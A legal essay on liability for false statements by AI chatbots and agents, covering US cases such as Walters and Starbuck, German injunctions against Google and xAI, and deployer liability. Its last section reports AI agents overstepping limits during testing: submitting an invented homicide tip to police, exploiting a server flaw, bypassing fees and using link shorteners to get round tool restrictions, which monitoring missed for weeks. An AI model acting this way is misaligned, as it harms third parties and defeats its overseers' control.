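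The judge in Walters did not rule out that a developer could be negligent. A claimant who identified a particular precaution and proved that a careful company would have taken it would be making a different argument from Walters's. Goldman sees a difficulty with that argument too, because OpenAI is so prominent that it more or less sets the industry standard a court would measure it against.

Cason also found that Walters was a public figure for this purpose and had not proved actual malice. Walters's lawyers had objected that there was no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation before ChatGPT's false statement. On malice, they argued that OpenAI must have known it was circulating falsehoods because it constantly warned users about false answers. They quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Cason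 instead treated the warnings as evidence of care, along with unrebutted expert testimony that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce errors.

Her view fits the usual meaning of actual malice better, because the test concerns the particular statement. A newspaper editor does not act with actual malice merely by knowing that tomorrow's paper will probably contain a mistake.

The third ground was damages. Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

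One trial court decided *Walters*, on unusually weak facts. Haynes Boone lists circumstances that might change the result, including several readers, a reader who believes the output, a complaint to the company and documented financial losses. Later claimants have alleged all of these.

### Starbuck's 22 statements

Robby Starbuck is a conservative activist and film-maker. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the opinion denying Google's motion to dismiss, sets out his allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage. In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, and a Google employee began corresponding with him. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had submitted her resignation. Google merged Bard into its newer Gemini product that month. Google's legal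 department received two written complaints from Starbuck, dated 31 July and 12 August 2025.

He sued over 22 statements that Google's AI tools made after those complaints, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had joined the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Starbuck says the software invented these claims and the sources it cited. Google does not contend that any of the claims are true. All 22 statements date from after the merger, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) presents the case as one about Bard.

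Google argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged publication, actual malice or damages. For this motion only, it assumed that AI output can be defamatory. Adams noted the assumption and took no position on whether a claim like Starbuck's is viable in principle.

She decided only that the claim may proceed to discovery, in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Delaware allows a claim to proceed if it could possibly succeed on the alleged facts, even if success is not probable, while federal courts require more. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), an interview with Volokh, calls Delaware's pleading rules unusually permissive.

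Adams's leniency is clearest on publication. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI "admitted" giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust the software on this one point while calling it a habitual source of falsehoods. Adams replied that the number might be right, and that she could not infer the opposite in Google's favour. A chatbot would not normally have access to such a count, and the figure's precision is not evidence of its accuracy, but Google's records may show how many people asked about Starbuck. He also alleges that his children and colleagues saw false statements, and that two people approached him about what they had read. He will eventually have to identify these two, which his own lawyer conceded could be a problem.

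Google relied heavily on *Walters*. Adams distinguished it mainly because Cason had ruled after discovery, with evidence of which warnings Riehl had seen and how he had reacted. Adams had no such evidence, and she declined to assume what Google's disclaimers said or who saw them, since Starbuck's complaint did not mention a disclaimer. Delaware law also does not require a reader to have believed the statement. On malice, Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false, whereas Starbuck says he told Google beforehand.

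Starbuck's claim for damages survived because he alleges emotional distress, including fear of an attack on his family. Distress counts as an injury under Tennessee law, which Google said applied. Adams cited *Austin v. Plese*, the dispute over a neighbour's Facebook post, in which the appeal court removed the damages for lost reputation but let the defamation claim stand. According to her citation, the US Supreme Court declined to review that case in 2026.

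### Bringing a state of mind home to a person

Actual malice is a state of mind, so when the defendant is a company, a court has to decide whose state of mind counts. Adams applied the established rule that the claimant must show that the people in the organisation who were responsible for the publication had that state of mind. When Starbuck sued, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) similarly noted that the malice has to be Google's, not the AI's.

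The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which created the actual malice standard. The newspaper had printed a civil-rights advertisement containing errors that its own news files would have revealed. The Supreme Court held that the files did not prove the paper knew of the errors, because the plaintiff had to show that the employees responsible for the advertisement knew, and they had not checked the files. Likewise, however many pages in Google's search index contradict the story about the shooting, they would not prove that anyone at Google knew it was false.

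A claimant suing a newspaper can question the reporter and editor about what they believed. It is much less clear whom Starbuck should question. Engineers trained the model, managers approved its release, other staff maintain its filters, and a lawyer presumably opened Starbuck's letters. Possibly none of them saw any of the 22 statements before a user did. The lawyer may have known that the accusations were false but had no control over the model, and the engineers who did may never have heard of Starbuck.

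Large companies will usually win if courts require one person to have both the knowledge and the responsibility. If courts instead combine what different employees knew, claimants will find malice easier to prove against a chatbot's developer than against a newspaper. Adams did not choose between these approaches and noted how little case law there is on the point. She said she was not convinced that Google's legal department had no part in policing the output, since managing AI tools is "certainly a team effort".

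### Prior notice

A complaint to the company can solve much of this problem, because it tells a specific employee about a specific falsehood. If the company then lets its software repeat the falsehood, it can no longer say that nobody there knew. The complaint has to identify the accusation, reach someone with the power to act, and arrive before the publication at issue.

Both letters came before all 22 statements, which helps Starbuck, but their contents are unknown because neither side gave them to the court. The letters could not quote answers that the software had not yet produced, so their value depends on whether they described the same accusations from earlier answers. A letter that covered only the accusation involving the white supremacist would not show that Google knew the shooting story was false. Adams thought it possible that the letters covered everything and reached the right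 people, which was enough for now.

James Keene, who says he is a former FBI operative, sued Google in federal court in Illinois (*Keene v. Google*). He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he complained twice that month and that, by his account, Google apologised privately. In September 2026 the judge let part of his claim proceed, treating him as a public figure who must prove actual malice. Google had pointed to a warning that AI "may include mistakes", but the parties disputed whether the warning had appeared.

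Keene's amended complaint of October 2026 adds later statements. One, from June 2026, again described him as serving life without parole. If he can prove that, it is close to ideal evidence of fault, because Google had known for about a year that the claim was false. Other summaries called him a gun dealer and a drug "kingpin". These are different accusations, and Google may have learned nothing about them from his complaints about the life sentence.

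Google also argued that Starbuck's complaint should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams found no authority requiring this, but the issue will probably come up again. An engineer cannot fix a model by deleting a stored sentence, and the same question can produce different answers at different times. A company can still filter out certain accusations when they appear with a certain name, or have the chatbot decline to answer questions about that person. A company that tried a filter and failed would have a reasonable defence to recklessness, while one that ignored the letter would not.

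### Reckless or deliberate design

Without prior notice, a public figure has to show actual malice in how the company designed or released the product. Walters relied on OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT made mistakes, and failed. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately engineered its AI to harm people whose politics its executives dislike. If he proved it, a disclaimer would hardly help Google, since a warning about accidental errors does not cover intentional ones.

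Starbuck's evidence for this so far is the chatbot's own output. Google responds that someone used manipulative prompts to obtain the "admission." Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not disregard it before discovery, because the software might conceivably be able to examine its own design and report it accurately.

A language model's statements about its developer's motives are weak evidence of those motives. The model generates descriptions of itself in much the same way as any other text, and an accusing question can easily produce a confession. Training does not ordinarily give a model access to its developer's motives. Starbuck will need internal documents or testimony from employees, and at trial he must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities.

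Adams also mentions the invented sources as possible evidence of malice. That inference makes sense for a reporter, who knows when he has made up a source, but it is weaker when software invents one and no employee finds out.

A narrower version of the design argument may have a better chance. Suppose a developer's own tests showed that its model often invented criminal convictions when asked about a named person's past, and the developer released it without applying an available fix. Its employees would know that answers of this type were likely to be false, even if they didn't know of any particular false statement. That is closer to doubting a given answer than OpenAI's general awareness that ChatGPT could make errors. No American court has yet found actual malice on that basis.

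### Wolf River Electric and ordinary negligence

A private claimant can usually avoid the inquiry into state of mind by proving negligence. The best example is *LTL LED v. Google*, brought by a Minnesota solar contractor that trades as Wolf River Electric. The firm noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land, a site that covers online advertising. Google's AI Overviews had stated that the state attorney general was suing Wolf River for deceptive sales practices, although he had never sued the firm. The summary cited four sources, none of which mentioned Wolf River. One was a press release about the attorney general's litigation against other solar companies.

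Unlike Walters, Wolf River has readers who believed the statement. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive told him the story was false. A non-profit withdrew from projects worth about $174,000. The firm also says that competitors repeated the story to potential customers. It estimates that it lost about $25 million in sales in 2024, though it has documented cancelled contracts worth about $388,000. Google's disclaimer appeared only after a user clicked "Show more" and, according to the complaint, did not include a warning that the statements might be untrue.

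Wolf River will still have to prove what a reasonable company would have done differently, which Walters did not prove. The citations may help, because Google's system gave four sources for an accusation against a named firm, and a simple automatic check would have shown that none of them contained the firm's name. Google could answer that such a check would block too many accurate summaries, or would not have been practical at the time. Experts can give evidence on both points. A finding against Google would not make it liable for every error.

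Wolf River could also use Google's response as evidence. Google said it "acted quickly to fix" the problem, but PPC Land reports that a search in November 2025, eight months after the firm sued, still produced the claim about the attorney general. If Wolf River proves only negligence, *Gertz* would probably limit it to recovering its actual losses, because a supposed government lawsuit over sales practices is a matter of public concern.

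No court has decided any of this. Google moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to the Minnesota state court on 9 January 2026 because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains that the 30 days began with a March 2025 letter claiming $24.7 million, and that Google waited until June. Volokh considers the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones because the firm appears to be a private figure with evidence of financial loss. No ruling on the merits has been reported since the January decision.

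### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protected the website operator in *Batzel v. Smith*. This federal law bars courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information that came from another "information content provider". The Act defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company can therefore host some material and be a content provider for other material.

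The argument against protecting AI output is that the user asked a question, the company's model wrote the answer, and nobody else had ever written that Starbuck shot a man. Volokh thinks Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. In Volokh's *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Goldberg, a tort scholar, agrees that companies offering AI tools are substantially more exposed to defamation claims than traditional internet platforms.

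The argument for Section 230 protection is that a model only rearranges what other people have written, in response to a user's request. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeal court held that Section 230 protected Google after a search result placed the words "indecency with a child" next to a man's name. The words appeared together because two unrelated cases were next to each other in a legal listing, and Google had merely shortened someone else's text. An AI Overview that turned the same listing into a statement that the man had committed the offence would mislead readers in a similar way.

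The two situations still differ, because the shortened result contained only words from the listing, while the Overview would contain a new assertion. The argument for protection is strongest when a summary accurately repeats a false source, and very weak for Wolf River if none of the cited pages mentioned the firm. The two suits that Volokh counted in June 2026 fall between these extremes. They allege that AI summaries overstated accusations in real documents, so a court would have to decide how much exaggeration makes a summary the company's own work.

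Google did not rest its motion in *Starbuck* on Section 230, so Adams had no reason to decide whether it applied, and the case does not help to settle the question. Her silence is not evidence that the defence would fail, although Google's choice may suggest that it did not consider the defence its best argument.

The First Amendment already shapes these cases because the actual malice rule comes from it. The Supreme Court adopted the rule so that fear of lawsuits would not silence critics of officials, including those who make honest mistakes. Developers can argue that the same concern applies to them. If every error about a politician could lead to damages, they might block all questions about politicians, and users would lose accurate answers too. The counterargument is that a chatbot has no honest belief for the rule to protect. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about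 a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at an early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

The two defences are hard to combine. Section 230 protects a company only if the words are someone else's, but claiming them as its own protected speech makes them easier to attribute to the company. Lawyers may plead inconsistent defences, and a company can also rely on its users' right to receive information, but a judge is likely to notice the conflict.

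### The same claims against an agent's deployer

It is often easier to prove what the deployer of an AI agent knew. The workshop owner who left an agent to answer her mail is one person, so nobody has to work out which department was responsible. If the driver phones her on holiday to say that he stole nothing, she leaves the agent running without correcting it, and it repeats the accusation the next day, the repetition is much more clearly her fault. The driver would not need to prove actual malice, but the mayor would. A call from the mayor would have to give her real reason to doubt the accusation, because a bare denial does not prove that she knew it was false.

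However, notice often comes too late to stop an agent's false statement, because the agent may send one e-mail or publish one post and the victim usually finds out afterwards. The complaint then helps with later statements, or with a claim that the deployer wrongly left the post online. With a chatbot, an early complaint can prevent many later publications, because the chatbot may generate the same falsehood for every new user.

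Because the agent handles the owner's inbox, it might answer the mayor's e-mailed complaint without the owner ever seeing it. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court held that failing to investigate is not actual malice, but that deliberately avoiding the truth can be. An owner who missed the complaint because she was on holiday probably did not act with actual malice. One who told the agent to keep complaints away from her because she suspected they were true probably did. Telling an agent to deal with responses itself, as MJ Rathbun's deployer did, is harder to classify, since it may show only a lack of interest.

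The design argument would concern the deployer's settings and instructions. A deployer who told an agent to publish damaging stories about the mayor whether or not they were true would be reckless in the ordinary sense. A general instruction to be outspoken would not be enough, because it is not evidence that the deployer doubted any particular statement. Logs could supply that evidence if they showed that the deployer had read three invented accusations from the agent and then let it publish a fourth unchecked. The deployer's knowledge would then be far more specific than anything Walters proved about OpenAI.

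Negligence is the most useful claim for a private victim, and Cason's objection to it has less force against a deployer. She feared a rule under which nobody could operate a language model, but a deployer can keep using the model and require approval before the agent writes to outsiders. The disclaimers that helped OpenAI may count against the deployer. OpenAI's terms, as quoted by the American think tank AEI, require users to "evaluate Output for accuracy." A deployer who accepted those terms and then let an agent publish unread text was warned of the risk in writing.

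The deployer also can't easily repeat OpenAI's argument about the reasonable reader. Riehl had chosen to use ChatGPT, seen its warnings and knew its faults. The timber supplier received an ordinary business e-mail in the owner's name and might not have known that software wrote it. Even a footer saying AI had helped write the message would give the supplier little reason to doubt a specific accusation from a company that knew its own drivers.

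Section 230 could give a deployer an argument that is harder for the developer to make. The statute protects users as well as providers, and in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) California's Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's article online. A deployer could claim that the developer, through its model, was the "other" content provider and that the deployer only passed the words on. But the deployer set the task, supplied the old e-mail about the driver and gave the agent an account to write from, which could make the deployer at least partly responsible for creating the message. Neither *Walters* nor *Starbuck* resolves that question.

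## The Munich ruling that Google's AI summaries are Google's own statements

A German court can order a company to stop repeating a false accusation made by its AI system without finding fault, whereas in the United States the accused person generally has to prove that somebody was at fault. Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I) issued such an order against Google on 28 May 2026, treating two of its AI Overviews as Google's own statements (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26).

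The order is a preliminary injunction, which a German court can grant quickly, before a full trial, on evidence such as sworn statements. The case concerned search summaries, not AI agents, and Google was both developer and deployer, as the defendants were in *Walters* and *Starbuck*.

### Two publishers and a search for "scam"

The claimants were a Munich publishing house with twelve imprints and an online shop, and a related company that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word "Betrugsmasche" ("scam") when someone typed the shop's name. Anyone who accepted the suggestion got an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps and frequent changes of name, and advised readers what to do.

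The Overview also tied the publishers to unrelated firms. None of its linked sources made that connection. The first source was a law firm's warning about a different business and did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers e-mailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later versions of the summary included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

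### Direct infringers, indirect infringers and fault

The claim relied on sections 823 and 1004 of the German Civil Code, which courts read together to protect the reputation of people and companies. A victim can demand that an infringer (*Störer*) stop an unlawful interference and not repeat it, regardless of the infringer's state of mind. But section 823 allows damages only for intentional or negligent harm. The publishers sought only an injunction, so the court did not have to examine whether Google's staff had been careless.

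A direct infringer violates someone's rights by its own conduct, while an indirect infringer willingly contributes to the violation in some other way, for example by supporting what someone else does. German courts have long treated search engines as indirect infringers (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine does not have to act until it receives specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance.

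A company loses that protection for content it makes its own. The test is whether a reasonable average user would think the company had taken responsibility for the content. Courts are supposed to be cautious about finding that a company has made content its own.

### Why a summary differs from a list of links

LG München I rejected Google's argument that it had only displayed other people's information. The court first noted that the Overview answered the query with a "Yes", reworded the material, arranged it under headings that no linked page used, and ended with advice. It then held that Google had to accept the results as its own because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to the public, and was the only one able to influence its algorithms. The court gave the most weight to the fact that the Overview contained accusations found on none of the linked pages.

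The court also examined why the law protects search engines. A search engine cannot investigate pages written by strangers, and the internet would be practically unusable without search engines. Neither reason seemed to apply to AI summaries. Google could check its summary against its source pages without contacting anyone, and people can navigate the internet with ordinary links. Google suggested at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

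Treating Google as an indirect infringer would also have left a gap in the publishers' legal protection. They could not sue the linked websites over an accusation the websites had never made, and Google would have had to act only if the falsehood was obvious. The court therefore also refused Google the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to companies hosting other people's material.

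The reasoning is most convincing for the invented connection, since nobody else had asserted it. Whether Google controls the summaries is harder to settle, because it can retrain, filter or switch off the system but does not choose the individual sentences.

### Why "users can check" failed

Google's lawyers argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court accepted that this might be true but rejected the defence, because a speaker does not usually escape liability just because the audience could have disproved the statement. German courts apply the same rule to newspapers. A front-page headline that is a complete statement on its own can be unlawful even if the article corrects it, since some people read only the front page.

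The judges added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to treat them as unreliable and check each link. This is a fair point, since Google promotes the feature as a way to save time.

In *Walters*, by contrast, OpenAI's warnings helped to defeat the claim. The Munich case does not settle whether a prominent warning would help a defendant in Germany, because the court found that the text gave no indication it might be unreliable. Even so, the headline rule suggests that a general warning beside a specific accusation would not help much.

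### Machine opinions and free expression

The court sorted the sentences into statements of fact and opinions. It treated the claim that the publisher was known for dubious practices as an opinion, and the German constitution protects opinions even when they are harsh or poorly reasoned. Google can in principle rely on that protection even though it is a foreign company.

The Overview received little protection as an opinion here. According to LG München I, the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express any person's conviction, so the Overview was mainly a commercial activity. The opinion also relied on the false connection with other firms, which weakened its protection further. The court did not separately weigh search users' interest in receiving such summaries, though they have little interest in a false one.

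Google had to show that its damaging statements of fact were probably true. It produced customer reviews with complaints about undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The court still banned the statements that the publishers failed to unlock paid content and ignored letters, because Google had put the complaints into its own words and reviews by unknown users did not prove them.

This part of the ruling covers more than invented facts. A review site that hosts an unproven complaint is normally liable only after notice, but if an AI summary states the complaint as fact, the summary's provider may be directly liable.

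### The order and Google's appeal

Each breach of the injunction can cost Google up to €250,000, and its managers can in theory face detention. Google objected that the disputed text no longer appeared, but this was not enough to avoid the injunction, because Google had not given the publishers a binding promise backed by a penalty and its algorithms might generate the same claims again.

Fault does matter at this later stage, because German courts punish only culpable breaches of an injunction. A company whose carefully tested filter fails once could therefore argue that it was not at fault.

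The publishers lost on two statements. One was that they worked with a particular debt collector. They had not shown that this was false, and the court did not consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it true. The other, about selling subscriptions and collecting debts dubiously, did not appear in either Overview. Google must pay 80% of the court costs and of the publishers' legal fees, and each publisher pays 10% of the court costs.

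The injunction also applies outside Germany. The court based this on the EU regulation under which member states recognise each other's judgments, so this reasoning would not help the publishers in an American court.

Google told DW, the German broadcaster, that it invests heavily in the quality of AI Overviews. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, it disagreed with the verdict and said the case was about "specific and narrow errors". Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google planned to appeal. No decision on the appeal has been reported. Preliminary injunction cases cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, so a nationally binding ruling will have to come from another case.

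### Grok in Hamburg and perfume in Berlin

The Hamburg Regional Court had already reached a similar result in an order of 23 September 2025 (LG Hamburg, 2025, case number 324 O 461/25). In August that year, @grok, the account of xAI's chatbot Grok, had replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The reply included the claim that Campact, a campaigning association, received a high share of its income from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any state money.

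The published order omits the defendant's name, but heise online's *LG Hamburg* and Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* identify it as xAI. The court held that the company had made the statement its own by presenting it on an account it operated, and that AI authorship was no defence. Grok described its statements as fact-based, which the court thought would lead users to trust them more.

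The Hamburg decision is a weaker precedent than the Munich ruling. Its reasoning takes up barely a page, the court held no oral hearing, and xAI did not try to show that the statement was true.

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of Google's role. In LG Berlin II (2026) (52 O 62/26 eV), a perfume company objected to AI summaries that named its brands and listed cheaper imitations. The court refused an injunction. It thought that an average user would recognise the summaries as a new format for search results, and that their content depended on what others had published, not on steering by Google.

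*KI Flash* (2026), a comparison by the law firm SKW Schwarz, considers the two rulings compatible. They differ largely because the Berlin case was about trademarks, which Google would have infringed only by using them in its own commercial communication, and because the perfume summaries mostly stayed close to the linked pages. The two courts still disagree about control, because Munich inferred it from Google's power over the algorithms and Berlin did not. The Decoder expects Google to cite the Berlin judgment in its appeal.

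### Whether a complaint must come first

The Munich court didn't decide when a company's duty to check an AI statement begins, a question that matters a great deal for AI agents. It remarked that the duty might arise only once someone has pointed out that the statement may be unlawful. The publishers had complained twice, so the court didn't have to settle the question.

*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a more recent case at the Aachen Regional Court that also involved a complaint. Google's AI Mode, which answers questions in its own text, had attributed another professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to a doctor. The doctor wrote to Google the day he found out, in August 2026, and Google declined to act. The court then barred the false answers by preliminary injunction.

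In a case before the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, liability did not depend on an earlier complaint. The judgment of 12 May 2026 (4 UKl 3/25), published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, concerns a cosmetic clinic whose website chatbot described its two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They had no such qualification. The clinic switched off the chatbot as soon as it received a warning letter, then had it repaired, but still lost the case and had to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning.

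The Hamm court applied unfair-competition law to a business's advertising about itself, so its ruling may not apply to accusations against third parties. The court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

### Developer or deployer

The clinic in Hamm is the closest German example of a deployer that did not build its own AI. The clinic said a contractor had developed, configured and trained the chatbot using only the clinic's own, accurate texts. It argued that the software worked autonomously and that no human had chosen the individual answers.

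The court held that the answers were the clinic's conduct even though the clinic had not told the chatbot to give them. The clinic had chosen to run the chatbot and could limit what it said, as it showed when it stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter for the word "Facharzt" ("specialist"). The court considered the chatbot a technical means of communication over which the clinic had sufficient control.

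The same reasoning would probably make the workshop owner a direct infringer if her mail agent called a driver a thief. The supplier received a business letter from her address and would naturally assume it stated the workshop's view. She also decided which mailbox the agent could read and whether replies went out without approval. Unlike the clinic, she may have no contractor who can add a filter, but she can change the agent's instructions or turn it off.

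The developer's position is less certain. A claimant could point out that LG München I called Google a "provider" under the EU's AI Act, a term that also covers companies that develop an AI system and put it on the market. But the court mentioned this only in passing, and held that the Act gave the publishers no claim. It attributed the Overviews to Google because Google offered the answers on its own search page and could compare them with their sources. The developer of a mail agent does not present the letter to the supplier, and usually has no legitimate reason to read the old e-mails it is based on.

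A court might instead treat the developer as an indirect infringer, with a duty to act once the driver complains. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers may be able to block the accusation, but one that gave away software for people to run at home cannot. German law allows claims against several infringers at once, so the developer's involvement would not release the owner from liability.

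The MJ Rathbun post is harder because its readers saw an AI agent's name and no human's. The Hamburg decision suggests that this would not protect the deployer, since @grok was openly a chatbot and the company operating the account was still held responsible. A German court could order the deployer to remove false statements of fact without deciding whether giving the agent a combative personality was negligent. Most of the post was opinion, though. The deployer could claim less protection for opinions that no person held, but these were based on at least one true fact, that Shambaugh had closed the request.

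Deployers might use the Berlin argument for an agent that compiles web research, if its report stays close to the linked pages and readers can see that it is a summary. The argument is much less suitable for the letter about the driver, which looks nothing like a search result.

An injunction would also do less for the driver than for the publishers, because the mail agent had sent its one letter before he knew about it. He could get an order against a repetition, which would require the owner to restrain the agent or stop using it. If he lost work because of the letter and wanted compensation, he would have to prove that she was at least negligent.

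## The false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police

The Munich court could ban a false statement without asking what anyone at Google knew, but giving false information to the police is usually a crime only if somebody knew it was false. In July 2026 a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real, unsolved killing. Its developer, Anthropic, disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Unlike the products in *Walters* and *Starbuck*, the model was working as an AI agent. It opened web pages, filled in a form and submitted it, and nobody approved the steps.

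### A task on randomly chosen pages

Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5 the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model had to think of something a visitor might do on each page and then do it. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

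One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police ask the public for information about open homicide cases. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model wrote in the tip form that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of the killer. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

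Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. Anthropic did not find the tip in its own test logs until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police say Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, while Anthropic says it did so on 8 October.

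Most of the delay was therefore in detection. An automated test can produce far more records than people can read, so a developer depends on monitoring software to flag unusual ones, and Anthropic's software evidently missed this one. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". A technical review took up the last nine or ten days of the delay, and Anthropic maintains that it told the police as soon as the review ended. The police called the whole delay "unacceptable".

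### The other incidents and the dispute over impact

Anthropic sorts the unintended actions into four groups. Claude models submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a software flaw to run commands on an outside server, accessed data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching pages. In one case, a model helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. A State Department spokesman said a model under test had submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

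Anthropic describes most of these actions as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. This does not explain the police tip very well, because Claude had to make up a task and perform it, and nothing blocked it from doing so. More specifically, Anthropic says that Claude was apparently producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but that this view may change.

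Anthropic says the incidents it has identified had "minimal real-world impact" and that, to its knowledge, none involved customer data. The police agree that nobody broke into their systems, but object that an AI system presented fabricated information as if it came from a person who knew something about a homicide. They also point out that unsolved cases involve grieving families. The harm in this case was probably small, as Anthropic says, because the tip was caught by a spam filter that Anthropic did not control. Otherwise, a detective might have taken the tip seriously and spent days looking for a witness who did not exist.

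### Whose knowledge could count

Section 4906 of Pennsylvania's Crimes Code makes it an offence to knowingly give the police false information with intent to implicate another person. Pretending to give them information about an incident while knowing that one has none is a lesser offence, punishable by up to a year in prison. The Philadelphia tip closely fits the lesser offence. If an Anthropic employee had typed the same words as a joke, a prosecutor would have had a simple case against that employee.

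English law has a comparable offence of wasting police time by knowingly making a false report, including one suggesting that the person has information relevant to an inquiry (Criminal Law Act 1967, section 5). The offence would be harder to prove on the same facts, even against a human, because the police spent no time on the tip until Anthropic told them about it.

The model cannot commit either offence. A human tester could argue that he was only entering sample text and thought the form was a dummy, and a court would consider whether to believe him. Anthropic gives much the same explanation for Claude's actions, but the law gives no weight to software's intent.

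The employees who designed the test are the most likely human defendants. They knew that the model would act on real websites, and may well have expected it to invent text for the forms it found. But nothing suggests they knew that it had opened a police page. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that this requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A random selection of pages was unlikely to include a police tip form, and failing to read logs promptly is not a deliberate step to avoid learning what the model did.

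A prosecutor might instead try to combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeal court allowed this against a bank that had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. Each employee could have known some of the facts. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have known anything about the tip on 18 July, so there was nothing to combine. The company knew by 28 September, but section 4906 punishes people for giving false information, not for failing to withdraw it.

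Anthropic might not have been guilty even if an employee had sent the tip. Under section 307 of the Crimes Code, a company generally commits an offence of this kind only if its board or a senior manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated it. A junior employee's prank would not usually meet that test. The police could still charge the employee, but there may be nobody to charge when software sends the tip.

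The legal position would change if this happened again. A manager who knew that a test was regularly sending invented tips to the police, and let it continue, would find it hard to deny knowing that it would send more. Anthropic's decision to take its evaluations offline therefore protects its managers as well as the public.

Proving intent is also an obstacle in the other incidents. The main American hacking law requires intent, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. The researcher with the statistics project presumably wanted the data, but that does not show intent to get around the fee. If the visa applications contained false statements, federal law would again require that a person made them knowingly. The law professor Gabriel Weil warns that in such cases there may be nobody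 liable.

### If the tip had named someone

The tip accused no identifiable person, so nobody could sue over it for defamation. But the page could easily have mentioned a neighbour whom the police once questioned, and the model could have written that it saw him running away. That accusation would have been false and very damaging. The neighbour might still have failed to prove publication if the tip had stayed among the spam, because the first person to read it would already have known that software had invented it.

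If a detective had read the tip in July, Anthropic could have claimed privilege, a defence that protects some statements even when they are false and defamatory. Many places give either absolute or qualified privilege to statements made to the police, so that witnesses are not afraid to come forward.

An absolute privilege protects a speaker from a defamation claim even if they lied deliberately. England gives complaints to the police this protection, as the Court of Appeal held in *Westcott v Westcott* (2008), where a woman had accused her father-in-law of assault. Most American states give only a qualified privilege. To defeat it, the claimant usually has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, acted from spite or another improper purpose, or spread the accusation further than necessary. California used to protect these reports absolutely,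 but since 2021 it has not protected reports that are knowingly or recklessly false.

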